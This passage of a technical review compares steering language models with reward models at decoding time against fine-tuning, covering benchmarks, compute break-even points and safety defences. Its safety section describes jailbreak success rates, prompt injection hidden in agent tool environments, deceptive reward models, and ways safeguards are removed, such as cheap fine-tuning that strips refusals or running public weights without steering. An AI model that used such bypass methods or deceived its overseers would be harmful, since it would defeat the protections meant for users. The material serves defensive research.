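Because the quality of the reward model matters so much, a builder needs a way to compare candidates. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In the first five, the reward model must score the one acceptable answer above three others, so guessing would score 25%. Questions in the ties area, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. The reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer and give them similar scores.

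Malik and colleagues checked whether these scores predict useful results. They had one 8B model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and used each of 113 reward models to select the best answer. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the answers it chose was 0.87. The factuality score was the best single predictor, and the mathematics score was especially predictive of performance on mathematics and programming tasks.

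The benchmark was a much weaker guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8B model with PPO using 17 of the reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed similarly. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models therefore hardly improved the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse RLHF results.

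The best-of-N result is more relevant to steering a frozen model, but it covers only 16 finished answers from one model, so it can't show how a reward model behaves at N = 1,000 or on an unfinished answer. The ties score matters more for steering than for best-of-N because best-of-N uses only the ranking of answers, while the steering rule uses the size of the gap between their scores. With λ = 1, an arbitrary one-point gap between two equally good answers multiplies the probability of one relative to the other by 2.7.

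A sensible procedure is to shortlist reward models by their scores in the relevant areas, then test them on answers from the models to be steered. A few hundred prompts with checkable answers or human ratings are enough to plot true quality against N and see where it peaks. If there are several models, the builder should test each one's answers separately, because a reward model that is accurate on one model's writing may overrate another's. It also helps to read the highest-scoring answers at the largest N, where overrated answers are most common.

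## Safety steering under adversarial prompts

Some users try to obtain harmful output with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Researchers measure a defence by its attack success rate, the percentage of jailbreaks that still produce a harmful answer. Steering towards a safety reward is one defence, but Mudgal and colleagues found that alignment methods improve safety inconsistently, and urged extreme caution in using them for that purpose.

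### The case for checking the answer

*Steering Generative AI on the Fly*, a doctoral thesis, argues that fine-tuning produces static policies that can't adapt to adversarial prompts missing from the training data. A system steered during decoding scores each continuation as it appears, so it can react to harmful text even if the prompt seemed safe.

The reward model, like the language model, is fixed before the attack, but steering still helps because it adds a second model with a different task. The language model responds to a prompt that the attacker wrote, while the reward model scores an answer that the attacker controls only indirectly. A disguise may hide the purpose of a request, but an answer that is useful to the attacker still has to contain the harmful information. The defence therefore works as long as the attack doesn't fool both models.

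*Immune* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to models that accept images as well as text. The base model already has some safety training. At each step, Immune takes ten candidate tokens and raises the probability of those with a higher predicted safety reward. The table shows averages across several open models, including LLaVA-1.6, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL. MM-Vet tests ordinary image understanding.

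| Defence | Attack success rate | MM-Vet score | Seconds per answer, LLaVA-1.6 | Seconds per answer, Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.56% | 34.07 | 3.48 | 1.91 |
| AdaShield (adds a safety instruction to the prompt) | 24.63% | 27.25 | 3.58 | 2.01 |
| CoCA (amplifies a safety principle's effect on the logits) | 35.03% | 31.25 | 7.01 | 7.43 |
| Immune | 11.51% | 33.75 | 4.93 | 4.57 |

Immune reduced successful attacks the most and lowered the MM-Vet score by less than 1%, but it more than doubled Qwen-VL's response time. However, for one group of image prompts about economic harm, it raised MiniGPT-4-13B's attack success rate from 16% to 22%.

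Ghosal and colleagues also compared Immune with a version of Qwen-VL that other researchers had tuned with DPO. To keep the preferences the same, Ghosal and colleagues steered the original model with the reward implied by the DPO model. Attacks succeeded 23.0% of the time on the original model, 18.1% on the DPO model and 8.6% with Immune. They succeeded 15.3% of the time when Mudgal and colleagues' method steered the original model, so the way a system estimates future reward mattered more here than the choice between Mudgal and colleagues' method and DPO.

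MM-Vet doesn't test whether a defence refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, and such refusals are easy to miscount. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) audited 28,000 outputs from other defences that leave the weights unchanged. A keyword search had flagged 54.6 times as many refusals as the audit estimated, mainly because it matched safety text that a defence itself had added. The audit estimated the true refusal rate on harmless requests at 0.52%.

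All of Immune's tests used fixed sets of prompts. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who revise their prompts after each failure or who know about the defence. If attempts were independent and each succeeded at the average attack success rate under Immune, an attacker who simply tried six times would succeed at least once 52% of the time, about the same as with one attempt on an undefended model.

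### What Immune's theorem covers

Immune also comes with a theorem about its shortfall, which is the average safety reward of an ideal policy on ordinary prompts minus that of the steered system on adversarial ones. The bound is

shortfall ≤ R_max × √((R_avg − R_min) / (2ω)) + α × KL(π* ‖ π₀)

R_max is the highest possible safety reward, and R_avg and R_min are the average and lowest rewards of ordinary prompts. As before, α is 1/λ, and the last term measures how far the ideal policy π* is from the reference model. The theorem assumes that the attacker picks prompts with probability proportional to their ordinary probability times exp(−reward/ω). The smaller ω is, the further the attacker strays from ordinary prompts.

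Suppose safety rewards range from 0 to 1 and ordinary prompts average 0.9. At ω = 0.5, the first term of the bound alone is 0.95, which is almost the whole range. It falls to 0.3 at ω = 5, but the attacker assumed at that setting can change the relative probability of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.22. A real attacker can send the same carefully written prompt every time, so the bound provides almost no information about real attacks. It also measures safety with the same reward model that steers decoding, so an unsafe answer counts as safe if that model mistakenly gives it a high score.

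Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) described the theorem as "provable guarantees against jailbreaks" in an earlier version of the abstract, but in the published version they claimed only "insights on why it improves safety".

### Safety as a limit

If a system adds a safety reward to a helpfulness reward, a very helpful answer can make up for some harm. The alternative is to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, limit the average harm. They score each answer by

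helpfulness − p × harm

and use a small set of prompts to find the price p at which average harm just meets the limit. This price can then go into best-of-N or, with a weaker justification, into a token-level method. On 1,024 prompts from a safety dataset, a model fine-tuned under the same kind of limit had the best balance of helpfulness and safety. Best-of-N was the best steering method, while the token-level methods, including ARGS and CD-Q, were less helpful than the unsteered model according to separate reward models.

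Limiting average harm is a weak safeguard against attackers. If 99 answers cause no harm and one causes 100 units, the average is only 1 unit. The penalty on harm is also right only for prompts like those used to set it, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, and attackers choose different kinds of prompts.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, limit the harm in every single answer. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget d and adds the remaining budget z to the state, next to the prefix. After each token,

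new z = (z − harm of the token) / γ

where γ is a discount factor and z starts at d. With γ = 1 and a budget of 10, a passage that causes 3 units of harm leaves 7, and a further 8 units would bring the budget to −1. Once z reaches zero or below, the theory assigns the answer an infinite cost. A policy with any chance of overspending then has an infinite average cost, so it can't be optimal if some other policy has a finite one. Ji and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy stays within budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one.

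The guarantee assumes that harm is never negative (otherwise later text could restore some of the budget), that the model always has some way to answer within budget, and that the system finds the optimal policy. It also covers only harm as measured by the cost model. In practice, InferenceGuard only approximates the optimal policy, by sampling blocks of text and using a small trained network to predict which ones will end within budget. It kept 91.04% of answers within budget for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which was trained for safety. The failures on Alpaca-7B show that the theorem's guarantee does not fully hold for the algorithm. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

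A simpler limit applies to each token. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, train a network to predict the chance that the frozen model will finish a prefix safely. They remove every token for which this chance is below a threshold c, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If the predictions are exact, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

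c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p

where p is the chance that the unsteered model answers a prompt safely, and the average is over prompts whose answers turn out safe. With p = 0.99 for every prompt, the bound is 1% at c = 0.5 and 9% at c = 0.9.

The filter can also make a rare refusal certain. Suppose that under attack, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 and "Sure" a probability of 0.99. Suppose also that the response has a 0.99 chance of ending safely after "Sorry" and a 0.01 chance after "Sure". The steering rule raises the probability of "Sorry" to only 2.6% at λ = 1, but to 99.5% at λ = 10. A filter with c = 0.5 raises it to 100%.

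Einbinder and colleagues argue that the filter is less sensitive to errors, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. An attack on the scorer may cause such an error. If the scorer wrongly gives "Sure" a 0.6 chance of a safe ending, the filter keeps both tokens and the probability of "Sorry" falls back to 1%, whereas the steering rule at λ = 10 still gives "Sorry" a probability of 33%.

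### When an attack makes safe answers rare

A selection method can return a safe continuation only if the model proposes one. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection can fail badly in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Training for reasoning had weakened the refusals of one such model, R1-Onevision. Its attack success rate on Hades, a set of image-based attacks, was 69.07%, compared with 19.13% for the model it came from. Ghosal and colleagues sampled up to 20 versions of the next reasoning step and kept the safest. On all three models they tested, even the best of 20 remained below their safety threshold.

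An attacker can worsen the coverage problem from the previous section by making safe candidates rarer. If an attack lowers the probability of a safe step to 1 in 1,000, a set of 20 samples will include one only about 2% of the time. A token-level method that scores only the ten most likely tokens can miss a refusal in the same way. A pool of models might help, because a jailbreak written for one model may not stop another from refusing, and Collab would then have a refusal among its candidates. But it would also have the harmful candidates, so the outcome would depend on the reward model. The experiments on Immune and on reasoning models don't test whether a pool helps, because they steer one model at a time.

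Ghosal and colleagues' own method, SafeThink, changes the reasoning steps that the model proposes. A safety model scores each step, and if the score is too low, SafeThink discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and samples again. Across five models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on visual mathematics problems hardly changed (63.51% and 63.46%). Steering only the first one to three steps was usually enough, probably because the early steps set the plan that later ones follow.

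SafeThink had some advantages in these tests. Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using samples from the same four benchmarks, and the attacks in those benchmarks were written without knowledge of the phrase. An attacker who expects it could try to make the model ignore it.

### Poor returns from more search

More computation helps less against attacks than on mathematics. *Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested search methods against an attack that makes the model begin its answer by complying. Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, supplied the reward. Beam search extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the best, while Monte Carlo tree search tries out possible continuations before committing to one. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, with the same computation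 for every defence.

| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

The two more elaborate searches did worse than best-of-N because they call the reward model at every step, while best-of-N calls it once per answer. When beam search explored four continuations of each partial answer instead of two, attack success fell from 78% to 56%, but computation rose 2.6-fold. Qiu and colleagues add that harmful requests have no single right answer, so a system can't check its results by majority vote as it can in mathematics.

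SAFFRON-1 reduces the computation with a reward model that scores every possible next token in one call, as FaRMA does. It still needs a lot of search. Attack success on HEx-PHI fell from 82.7% with one partial answer to 33.6% with 64, an average of about eight percentage points per doubling. These tests stopped after 32 new tokens, so they can't show whether a longer answer would have turned harmful.

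### Misleading the safety score

SAFFRON-1 also shows how a safety score can be wrong. Qiu and colleagues prove that for a token missing from the training data, part of the predicted reward keeps its arbitrary initial value. They therefore forbid all such tokens. This prevents the error, but their example of missing tokens is non-English text, so the ban could make the model less useful in other languages.

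Over-optimisation is a greater danger on adversarial prompts than on ordinary ones. Under a strong attack, nearly every candidate response may be harmful, so the top-scoring one may be a harmful response that the reward model scored too highly. Combining several models adds another risk, because one of them may be deceptive, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

Harm is harder to recognise when a model acts through tools. *ToolHazard* (2026) studies attacks in which the user's request is harmless but instructions hidden in the agent's environment lead it to take unintended or risky actions. Whether sending a file is harmful can depend on who asked for it, so a score based only on the wording of the action may miss the harm. *ToolHazard* generates simulated environments for training agents against such attacks, but doesn't test whether steering would stop them.

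### Removing the defence

Steering is done by a program outside the model, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. Doing so requires no training and no skill in writing jailbreaks. Qiu and colleagues therefore say that their approach protects only closed models, where the developer controls how the model is run.

Refusals trained into a model's weights are only slightly harder to remove than steering. Qiu and colleagues cite an experiment that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training for $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and an attack that got past the refusals of Claude 3 and 3.5 every time without changing any weights. These figures are for older models and don't carry over to current ones, but they show that trained refusals need the same scrutiny as steering.

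| What the attacker can do | Refusals in the weights | Steering towards a safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts | Jailbreaks can bypass them | The answer must also get past the reward model |
| Fine-tune the model through the developer's service | A little training can remove them | Stays in place, but its predictions may no longer fit the altered model |
| Run the weights independently | A little training can remove them | Disappears at once |

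A developer who serves a closed model can combine trained refusals with steering by a reward model, so an attack has to defeat both. If the model's weights are public, the download includes the trained refusals but not the steering. It would therefore be a mistake to rely on steering to make an unsafe model acceptable if its weights might later be published or stolen.

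## Steering compared with fine-tuning

A developer who has a reward model can use it to fine-tune a language model's weights or to steer the model each time it writes an answer. Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute at the start but adds none to each answer, while steering usually takes little to set up but adds compute to every answer. The choice depends on how good the answers from each method are, how many answers the system will write, and how often the developer's goals for it will change.

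### The PaLM 2 experiments

Mudgal and colleagues published an early direct comparison in 2024, using PaLM 2-XXS, a very small Google model. They steered it with their prefix scorers and fine-tuned it with PPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with extra regularisation. For DPO and IPO, they sampled pairs of answers from the model as it trained and ranked them with the reward used for steering, so every method had the same signal. They then varied the strength of each method and plotted its results against the KL divergence from the original model.

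The first target was the length of a chat reply, which a program can measure without error. Best-of-N and blockwise selection with CD-Q produced the longest replies for a given divergence. Tokenwise steering also beat DPO and IPO. Blockwise selection with six samples matched best-of-50. This may be because, under the bounds given earlier, choosing among six samples allows a divergence of up to 0.96 per block, so three blocks allow up to about 2.9, the same as best-of-50.

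Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to improve. With a much larger PaLM 2 model as the judge, tokenwise steering offered little benefit. Blockwise selection did far better than PPO and IPO but didn't match best-of-N. The prefix scorers were probably the weak point. When Mudgal and colleagues tested them on pairs of finished answers, both picked the preferred one 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model, which best-of-N uses directly. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise selection beat IPO, the only fine-tuning method in that test, but again fell short of best-of-N.

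Longer blocks gave better results on helpfulness, up to the maximum tested length of 32 tokens. Mudgal and colleagues didn't try longer ones because they would have lost the efficiency advantage over best-of-N.

Two experiments tested whether steering could adapt to new mixtures of rewards and new models. In the first, steering for helpfulness made replies longer, and subtracting a length score during decoding kept the length down but made the replies somewhat less helpful. In the second, scorers trained for the XXS model did about as well as best-of-N when used with larger PaLM 2 models. Fine-tuning would have needed a new run for each new mixture and each new model.

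Combining steering with fine-tuning worked best. Blockwise selection applied to a DPO model needed 8 samples per block to match the results of steering alone with 32. Both systems had a total divergence of about 5, but in the combined system the DPO model supplied 2.5 of it. Since the divergence from selection grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, halving the divergence that selection must supply reduces the number of samples by much more than half.

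Comparing methods at equal divergence ignores computation, since a DPO model writes one answer while blockwise selection writes several in parallel. Mudgal and colleagues therefore compared them at fixed throughput, applying best-of-N to the DPO model with the same number of samples (4, 8 or 16). Blockwise selection still produced longer replies at every setting. They suggest that blockwise selection is strictly better than DPO, but they base this only on reply length. Their fixed-throughput test of helpfulness covered only methods that started from the DPO model, and blockwise selection and best-of-N performed equally well.

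### Results on newer models

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, came closer to an equal-compute test on a current type of model. Their method, QAlign, repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer, like the energy-based decoding described earlier, but accepts each new version with probability

min(1, exp((r_new − r_current)/β) × current length / new length)

The ratio of lengths corrects for longer answers having more points at which a rewrite can start. QAlign then takes a majority vote over all the versions. For open-ended tasks, it picks the version that overlaps most with the others.

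Faria and Smith compared steering the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B with using its published DPO version, which the model's developers had trained on 271,000 preference pairs. The reward model for steering was trained on the same preference data. Each method produced 1,024 answers per question, and the table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Test | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote | Starting model, majority vote | Starting model, best-of-N |
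|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 58.0 | 55.8 | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 | 87.9 | 86.3 | 74.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.5 | 45.4 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 62.5 | 62.7 | 59.4 | 57.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 75.4 | 76.2 | 72.6 | 59.3 |
| Average | 67.1 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 53.5 |

Steering has the higher average, but the DPO model is slightly ahead on three of the five tests. Without TruthfulQA, the two averages differ by only 0.3 points. The result also depends on the very large sampling budget, since the DPO model began with fewer errors and steering overtook it only as the number of answers grew. The low scores for best-of-N understate its best performance, because 1,024 samples was well past its peak.

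Generating the same number of answers with each method also only roughly equalizes their computation. QAlign rewrites half an answer at each step on average, so it generates about half as many tokens as independent sampling, but it also needs a reward-model call at each step. Its steps must run one after another, so the user waits much longer than with independent sampling.

*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method, TPO, that steers a language model through text instead of probabilities. The language model writes five answers, and a reward model identifies the best and the worst. The language model then explains why one is better, suggests improvements and writes five revised answers. Two rounds of revision make 15 answers in total. The paper compares TPO with models including a 70B model tuned with DPO on the same reward model's choices and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

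| System | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| DPO model | 23.1 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 34.9 | 36.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| TPO, 15 answers | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| TPO, 120 answers | 55.7 | 37.8 | 77.5 | 71.8 |

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers, and the correction changes the ranking here. With 15 answers, TPO beats Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the raw win rate but loses to it after the correction. TPO's lead over the DPO model shrinks from 17.4 points to 0.7. The improvement in mathematics can't come from length in the same way, but the fine-tuned models had only one attempt, so part of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

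TPO also improved models that already had preference training. It raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral Small, a 22B model, from 45.7% to 53.4%. But it requires a model that can criticise and revise its own work, and with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the reward fell from one round to the next.

Closing the gap between a pre-trained model and its fully tuned version is a harder test for steering. Wang and colleagues found that energy-based decoding closed much of this gap and occasionally all of it. But it increased the time per question for Qwen3-8B-Base from 12 to 128 seconds on tasks with objective answers and from 21 to 415 seconds on open-ended ones. They didn't use software that batches requests efficiently, so a production system would be faster.

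Fine-tuning also did better in two comparisons described earlier. These were the safety tests by Chittepu and colleagues and the summarisation test by Rashid and colleagues, where it did better because it was faster.

### How many answers pay for a training run

Fine-tuning becomes cheaper once the system has written enough answers. The break-even number is

(training cost of fine-tuning − training cost of steering) / (cost of a steered answer − cost of an ordinary answer)

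*HyperAlign* (2026) compares the total time that steering and training take for image generation, adding any training time to the time per image multiplied by the number of prompts. For 1,000 prompts, two steering methods took 66 and 83 hours, while the trained alternative took 8.83 hours, including 8 hours of training. The trained method takes less total time than the faster steering method after about 120 images.

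*Test-Time Preference Optimization* puts the computation for training its 70B DPO model at 72,840 petaFLOPs (one petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations) and for each steered answer at 9.3. *Textual Self-attention Network* (2025), which presents a related method, gives 11.78 per answer and the same figure for training. Both papers stress that a single steered answer takes less than 0.02% of the computation used in training. By these figures, steering takes more computation in total than training after about 7,800 answers with the first method or 6,200 with the second, which a busy service produces within minutes or hours.

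The training figure doesn't include the compute used to generate the DPO model's training data, which required five answers per prompt, about 320,000 in total. If each answer had 500 tokens, generating them would add about 22,000 petaFLOPs and raise TPO's break-even point to about 10,000 answers.

The table below compares other steering methods with the DPO run in Faria and Smith's test, which took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations for an 8B model. It assumes that answers have 128 tokens, that the language models, reward models and scorers each have 8 billion parameters, and that each token takes two operations per parameter. It also assumes that the reward model or scorer already exists and that the system reuses stored states. It leaves out the computation needed to read the prompt.

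| Method | Extra tokens generated per answer | Tokens scored per answer | Answers until fine-tuning is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scoring call per token, as in FaRMA | 0 | 128 | 8.5 million |
| Blockwise selection, 6 samples | 640 | 768 | 780,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 1,920 | 2,048 | 280,000 |
| Best-of-50 | 6,272 | 6,400 | 86,000 |
| QAlign, 1,024 steps | 65,000 | 66,000 | 8,300 |
| Collab, two models, one full rollout per candidate | 163,000 | 165,000 | 3,300 |

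At 100,000 answers a day, best-of-50 reaches the break-even point within a day and best-of-16 within three days, while one scoring call per token takes almost three months. Using a smaller scorer, with one billion parameters instead of eight, delays the break-even point for one call per token to 68 million answers. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026), a doctoral thesis, likewise describes reward-guided decoding with only a minor overhead.

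Longer answers make fine-tuning more favourable, especially compared with Collab. At 512 tokens, most of the break-even numbers fall to a quarter of their earlier values, but Collab's falls further, to about 210, because it needs more rollouts and each one is longer. Short rollouts would use less compute but reduce accuracy, as described earlier.

The compute needed for training varies at least as much as the compute needed for steering. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports 2 hours on an A100 graphics processor for DPO with 10,000 examples. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 771 hours on the faster H100 for a series of DPO runs on Llama 3 8B. Best-of-32 with Llama 3 8B took Kanai and colleagues 6.83 seconds per prompt on an A100 server. If one processor did that work and the models were of similar size, the single DPO run would take about as much processor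 time as 1,000 steered answers, and the series about as much as 400,000. A developer who expects to search for good training settings should include the whole search in the comparison.

Steering can also require training, since FaRMA and blockwise selection need a scorer. If training the scorer takes as much compute as the DPO run, fine-tuning uses less total compute from the first answer onward. A scorer that works on several models, as in the transfer experiments on PaLM 2, spreads the training compute across them.

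### What speculative methods save

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. *SPEC-RL* (2025) explains that the system accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, q/p), where p is the probability the small model gave the token and q is the probability the large model gives it. At the first rejection, the system draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution and discards the rest of the draft. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

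If each of k drafted tokens has a chance a of acceptance, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and k = 5, this is 3.7 (the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has 3.4, which doesn't match the formula). The same guide puts the usual speed-up at two to three times. This saves time but not arithmetic, because the large model still processes every drafted token, including those it rejects. Speculation therefore doesn't improve the break-even numbers in the table, and a fine-tuned model can use it as well.

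Strong steering also makes an ordinary draft model less useful. The average chance that a drafted token is accepted equals the overlap between the draft and steered distributions, calculated by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each token and summing over all tokens. In the earlier drug example, with the reference model as the draft, the overlap is 68% at λ = 1 but only 15% at λ = 4. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) points out that existing speculative methods assume an unaligned draft model.

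*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) builds the reward into the procedure. A small model supplies the candidates, and the system uses a reward model to approximate the tilted distribution of the large model. On reasoning tests, the method was more accurate than soft best-of-N with the small model, and in some settings more accurate than soft best-of-N with the large one. It reduced the total waiting time by up to 28%, which is useful but much smaller than the difference between one sample and fifty.

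### Access, changing goals and side effects

A developer's access to the model often determines the choice between steering and fine-tuning before cost becomes a factor. Fine-tuning requires the weights or a provider's fine-tuning service. Best-of-N requires only finished answers, while QAlign also requires an interface that can continue a partial answer. Tokenwise steering requires the logits, and Kanai and colleagues' method requires the model's internal activations. Systems that mix several models' tokens or logits usually also require a shared tokenizer.

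Steering has its clearest advantage when goals change, but fine-tuned models can still be adjusted somewhat after training. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes decoding-time realignment, which imitates DPO models trained with different values of the penalty β without training each one. This changes how strongly the model follows the preferences it was trained on, but not the preferences themselves.

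Personalisation makes the break-even calculation much more favourable to steering, because each user's training run has to be justified by that user's answers alone. Hardly anyone will ask one assistant for 86,000 answers or supply 10,000 preference pairs. However, a user's preference may be weak compared with the model's existing tendencies. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model answers a political question with a left-leaning text 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral answer at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. With λ = 1, the optimal policy gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, and fine-tuning with the same penalty would aim for the same proportion.

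Exaggerating the rewards to 3 and 0 raises the figure to 69%. The paper proves that if rewards must stay between zero and some maximum, it is best to give the maximum to answers above a threshold and zero to those below it. The threshold varies by prompt, and the system can estimate it from a sample of the model's answers. The maximum must still be moderate, because a very large one would bring back the risk of reward hacking.

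Fine-tuning can also damage skills it wasn't meant to change. When Song and colleagues tuned a 3B model for general preferences, its scores in mathematics and programming fell. Three large models guided by that small model kept their scores or improved slightly. On HumanEval, for instance, Gemma 2 27B went from 62.8% to 65.9%. Wang and colleagues may have seen the same damage in their tests of energy-based decoding. The steered model scored 47.6% on HumanEval without supervised fine-tuning and about 45.5% to 46% with it, but the difference is about three of the test's 164 problems and could be chance.

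Steering can lower the quality of a model's output even though it leaves the weights unchanged. In Song and colleagues' comparison, ARGS lowered the MT-Bench score of Llama 3 70B from 5.25 to 2.22 out of 10 and cut the scores of two other models by about half or more. But the developer can undo this damage immediately by switching the steering off.

Steered answers are harder to reproduce. Repeating one requires the same language model, reward model, steering strength, number of samples, block length and random seed, and an update to either model can change the result. But steering can make quality more consistent. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* found that reward scores varied less across repeated answers from the steered model than across those from the fine-tuned models, although the texts may still differ.

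### Training on steered answers

A developer can also use steering to produce training data. The steered system answers a large set of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the underlying model on those answers so that it writes similar ones without steering. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), a review of image and other diffusion models, calls this policy distillation. The steered system is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. Steering the improved student gives a better teacher, and the process can repeat.

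Most of the computation goes into generating the training data. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, answering 10,000 prompts with best-of-50 takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and one round of training on the chosen answers adds only 3%. The total is about an eighth of the computation for the DPO run, and the student model saves that much after generating roughly 10,000 further answers. With Collab as the teacher, generating the data would take three times as much computation as the DPO run, but the student would still need only about 10,000 answers to offset it, because each answer would also save more. In general, the number of answers needed to offset the computation is close to the number in the training set.

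DMAPO, the method in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, took a measured 13.8 processor-hours, with 13.2 spent generating and scoring answers and 0.6 spent on training. The developer can reuse the answers for other objectives with the same model.

The DPO model in the TPO comparison was trained on the best and worst of five answers per prompt, as chosen by the reward model. It writes only one answer per prompt, yet its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.3, almost the same as the 33.0 that TPO reached with 15 answers. In mathematics it kept little of TPO's gain, scoring 63.4 against TPO's 71.2. Training seems to transfer a style of answering more easily than the benefit of several attempts at a hard problem.

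The student model also learns the reward model's mistakes. But the developer can check the training answers with unit tests or human reviewers before training, and remove those the reward model scored too highly. A system that steers answers as it generates them rarely has time for such checks.

A developer who plans to keep steering a model after training should take that steering into account during training. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that the best model for a given decoding procedure is the solution of ordinary RLHF with a transformed reward. Its transformations for best-of-N improved win rates by up to 3–8%. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) studies tasks where one correct answer among N is enough. According to its theory, a model trained for four attempts outperforms one trained for a single attempt once the user allows two attempts, and a model trained for 16 becomes the best of the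 three at eight.

Another compromise is to freeze the main model and train a second model to revise its output. *DiffPO* (2025) does this sentence by sentence, with a revising model of up to 9 billion parameters. The paper reports better alignment and speed than both fine-tuning and steering baselines, with frozen models of up to 70 billion parameters.

### How to test the two fairly

The judge should not be the reward model that guided the steering. On two datasets in the TPO comparison, however, the score is the average reward from a model that also did the steering. For one of these datasets, the comparison also includes answers steered by a different reward model. The original reward model scored these answers at 0.1, compared with −2.8 for the DPO model, so the lead didn't depend on using the same model to steer and score. Human ratings, unit tests or a strong unrelated model would be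 better still.

A fair comparison should give each system the same amount of computation per answer, including reward-model calls. If a fine-tuned model is compared with best-of-16, it should also get 16 attempts and a way to choose among them. Training computation should be reported separately, since its importance depends on how many answers the system will generate. N should also be chosen carefully, because best-of-N performs worse when N is far above its best value, which makes every other method look better by comparison.

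Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and steering for helpfulness often produces them. Evaluations should therefore report average answer lengths and a length-controlled win rate. In the TPO comparison, controlling for length changed whether steering or Llama 3.1 70B Instruct came first.

Wins, ties and losses should be reported separately. In one of Kanai and colleagues' comparisons with best-of-N, GPT-4 rated each method better 25% of the time and rated the other 50% as ties. A win-tie rate, which counts ties as wins, would have given each method 75%. Counting a tie as half a win gives each method 50%, which correctly shows that the result was even.

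A system of several models has to beat its best member used alone on every prompt, and preferably also a rule that sends each prompt to the most suitable member. The developer should also compare it with a model fine-tuned on the same reward or data, as Xiong and colleagues did in their tests of FusionRoute. The developer should choose λ, N and the training settings on prompts separate from the test set, put similar effort into tuning each method, and report the uncertainty of every difference. For example, with 300 prompts and no ties, a win rate of 55% is within two standard errors of 50%.

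### Which method suits which situation

The recommendations below assume that the reward model has judged answers from the models in question well. If it hasn't, both steering and fine-tuning will optimize for the wrong thing, and a better reward model is needed before using either.

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| The provider offers only finished text | Best-of-N with a tested N |
| One stable goal, access to the weights and heavy traffic | Fine-tuning |
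| A prototype, or a few thousand answers in total | Best-of-N, or blockwise selection if a scorer exists |
| Goals that differ between users or change every week | Steering with adjustable rewards |
| The user must see the first words at once | Fine-tuning, or steering with one small scoring call per token |
| A fine-tuned model that faces a few difficult, valuable prompts | The fine-tuned model with best-of-N or blockwise selection on top |
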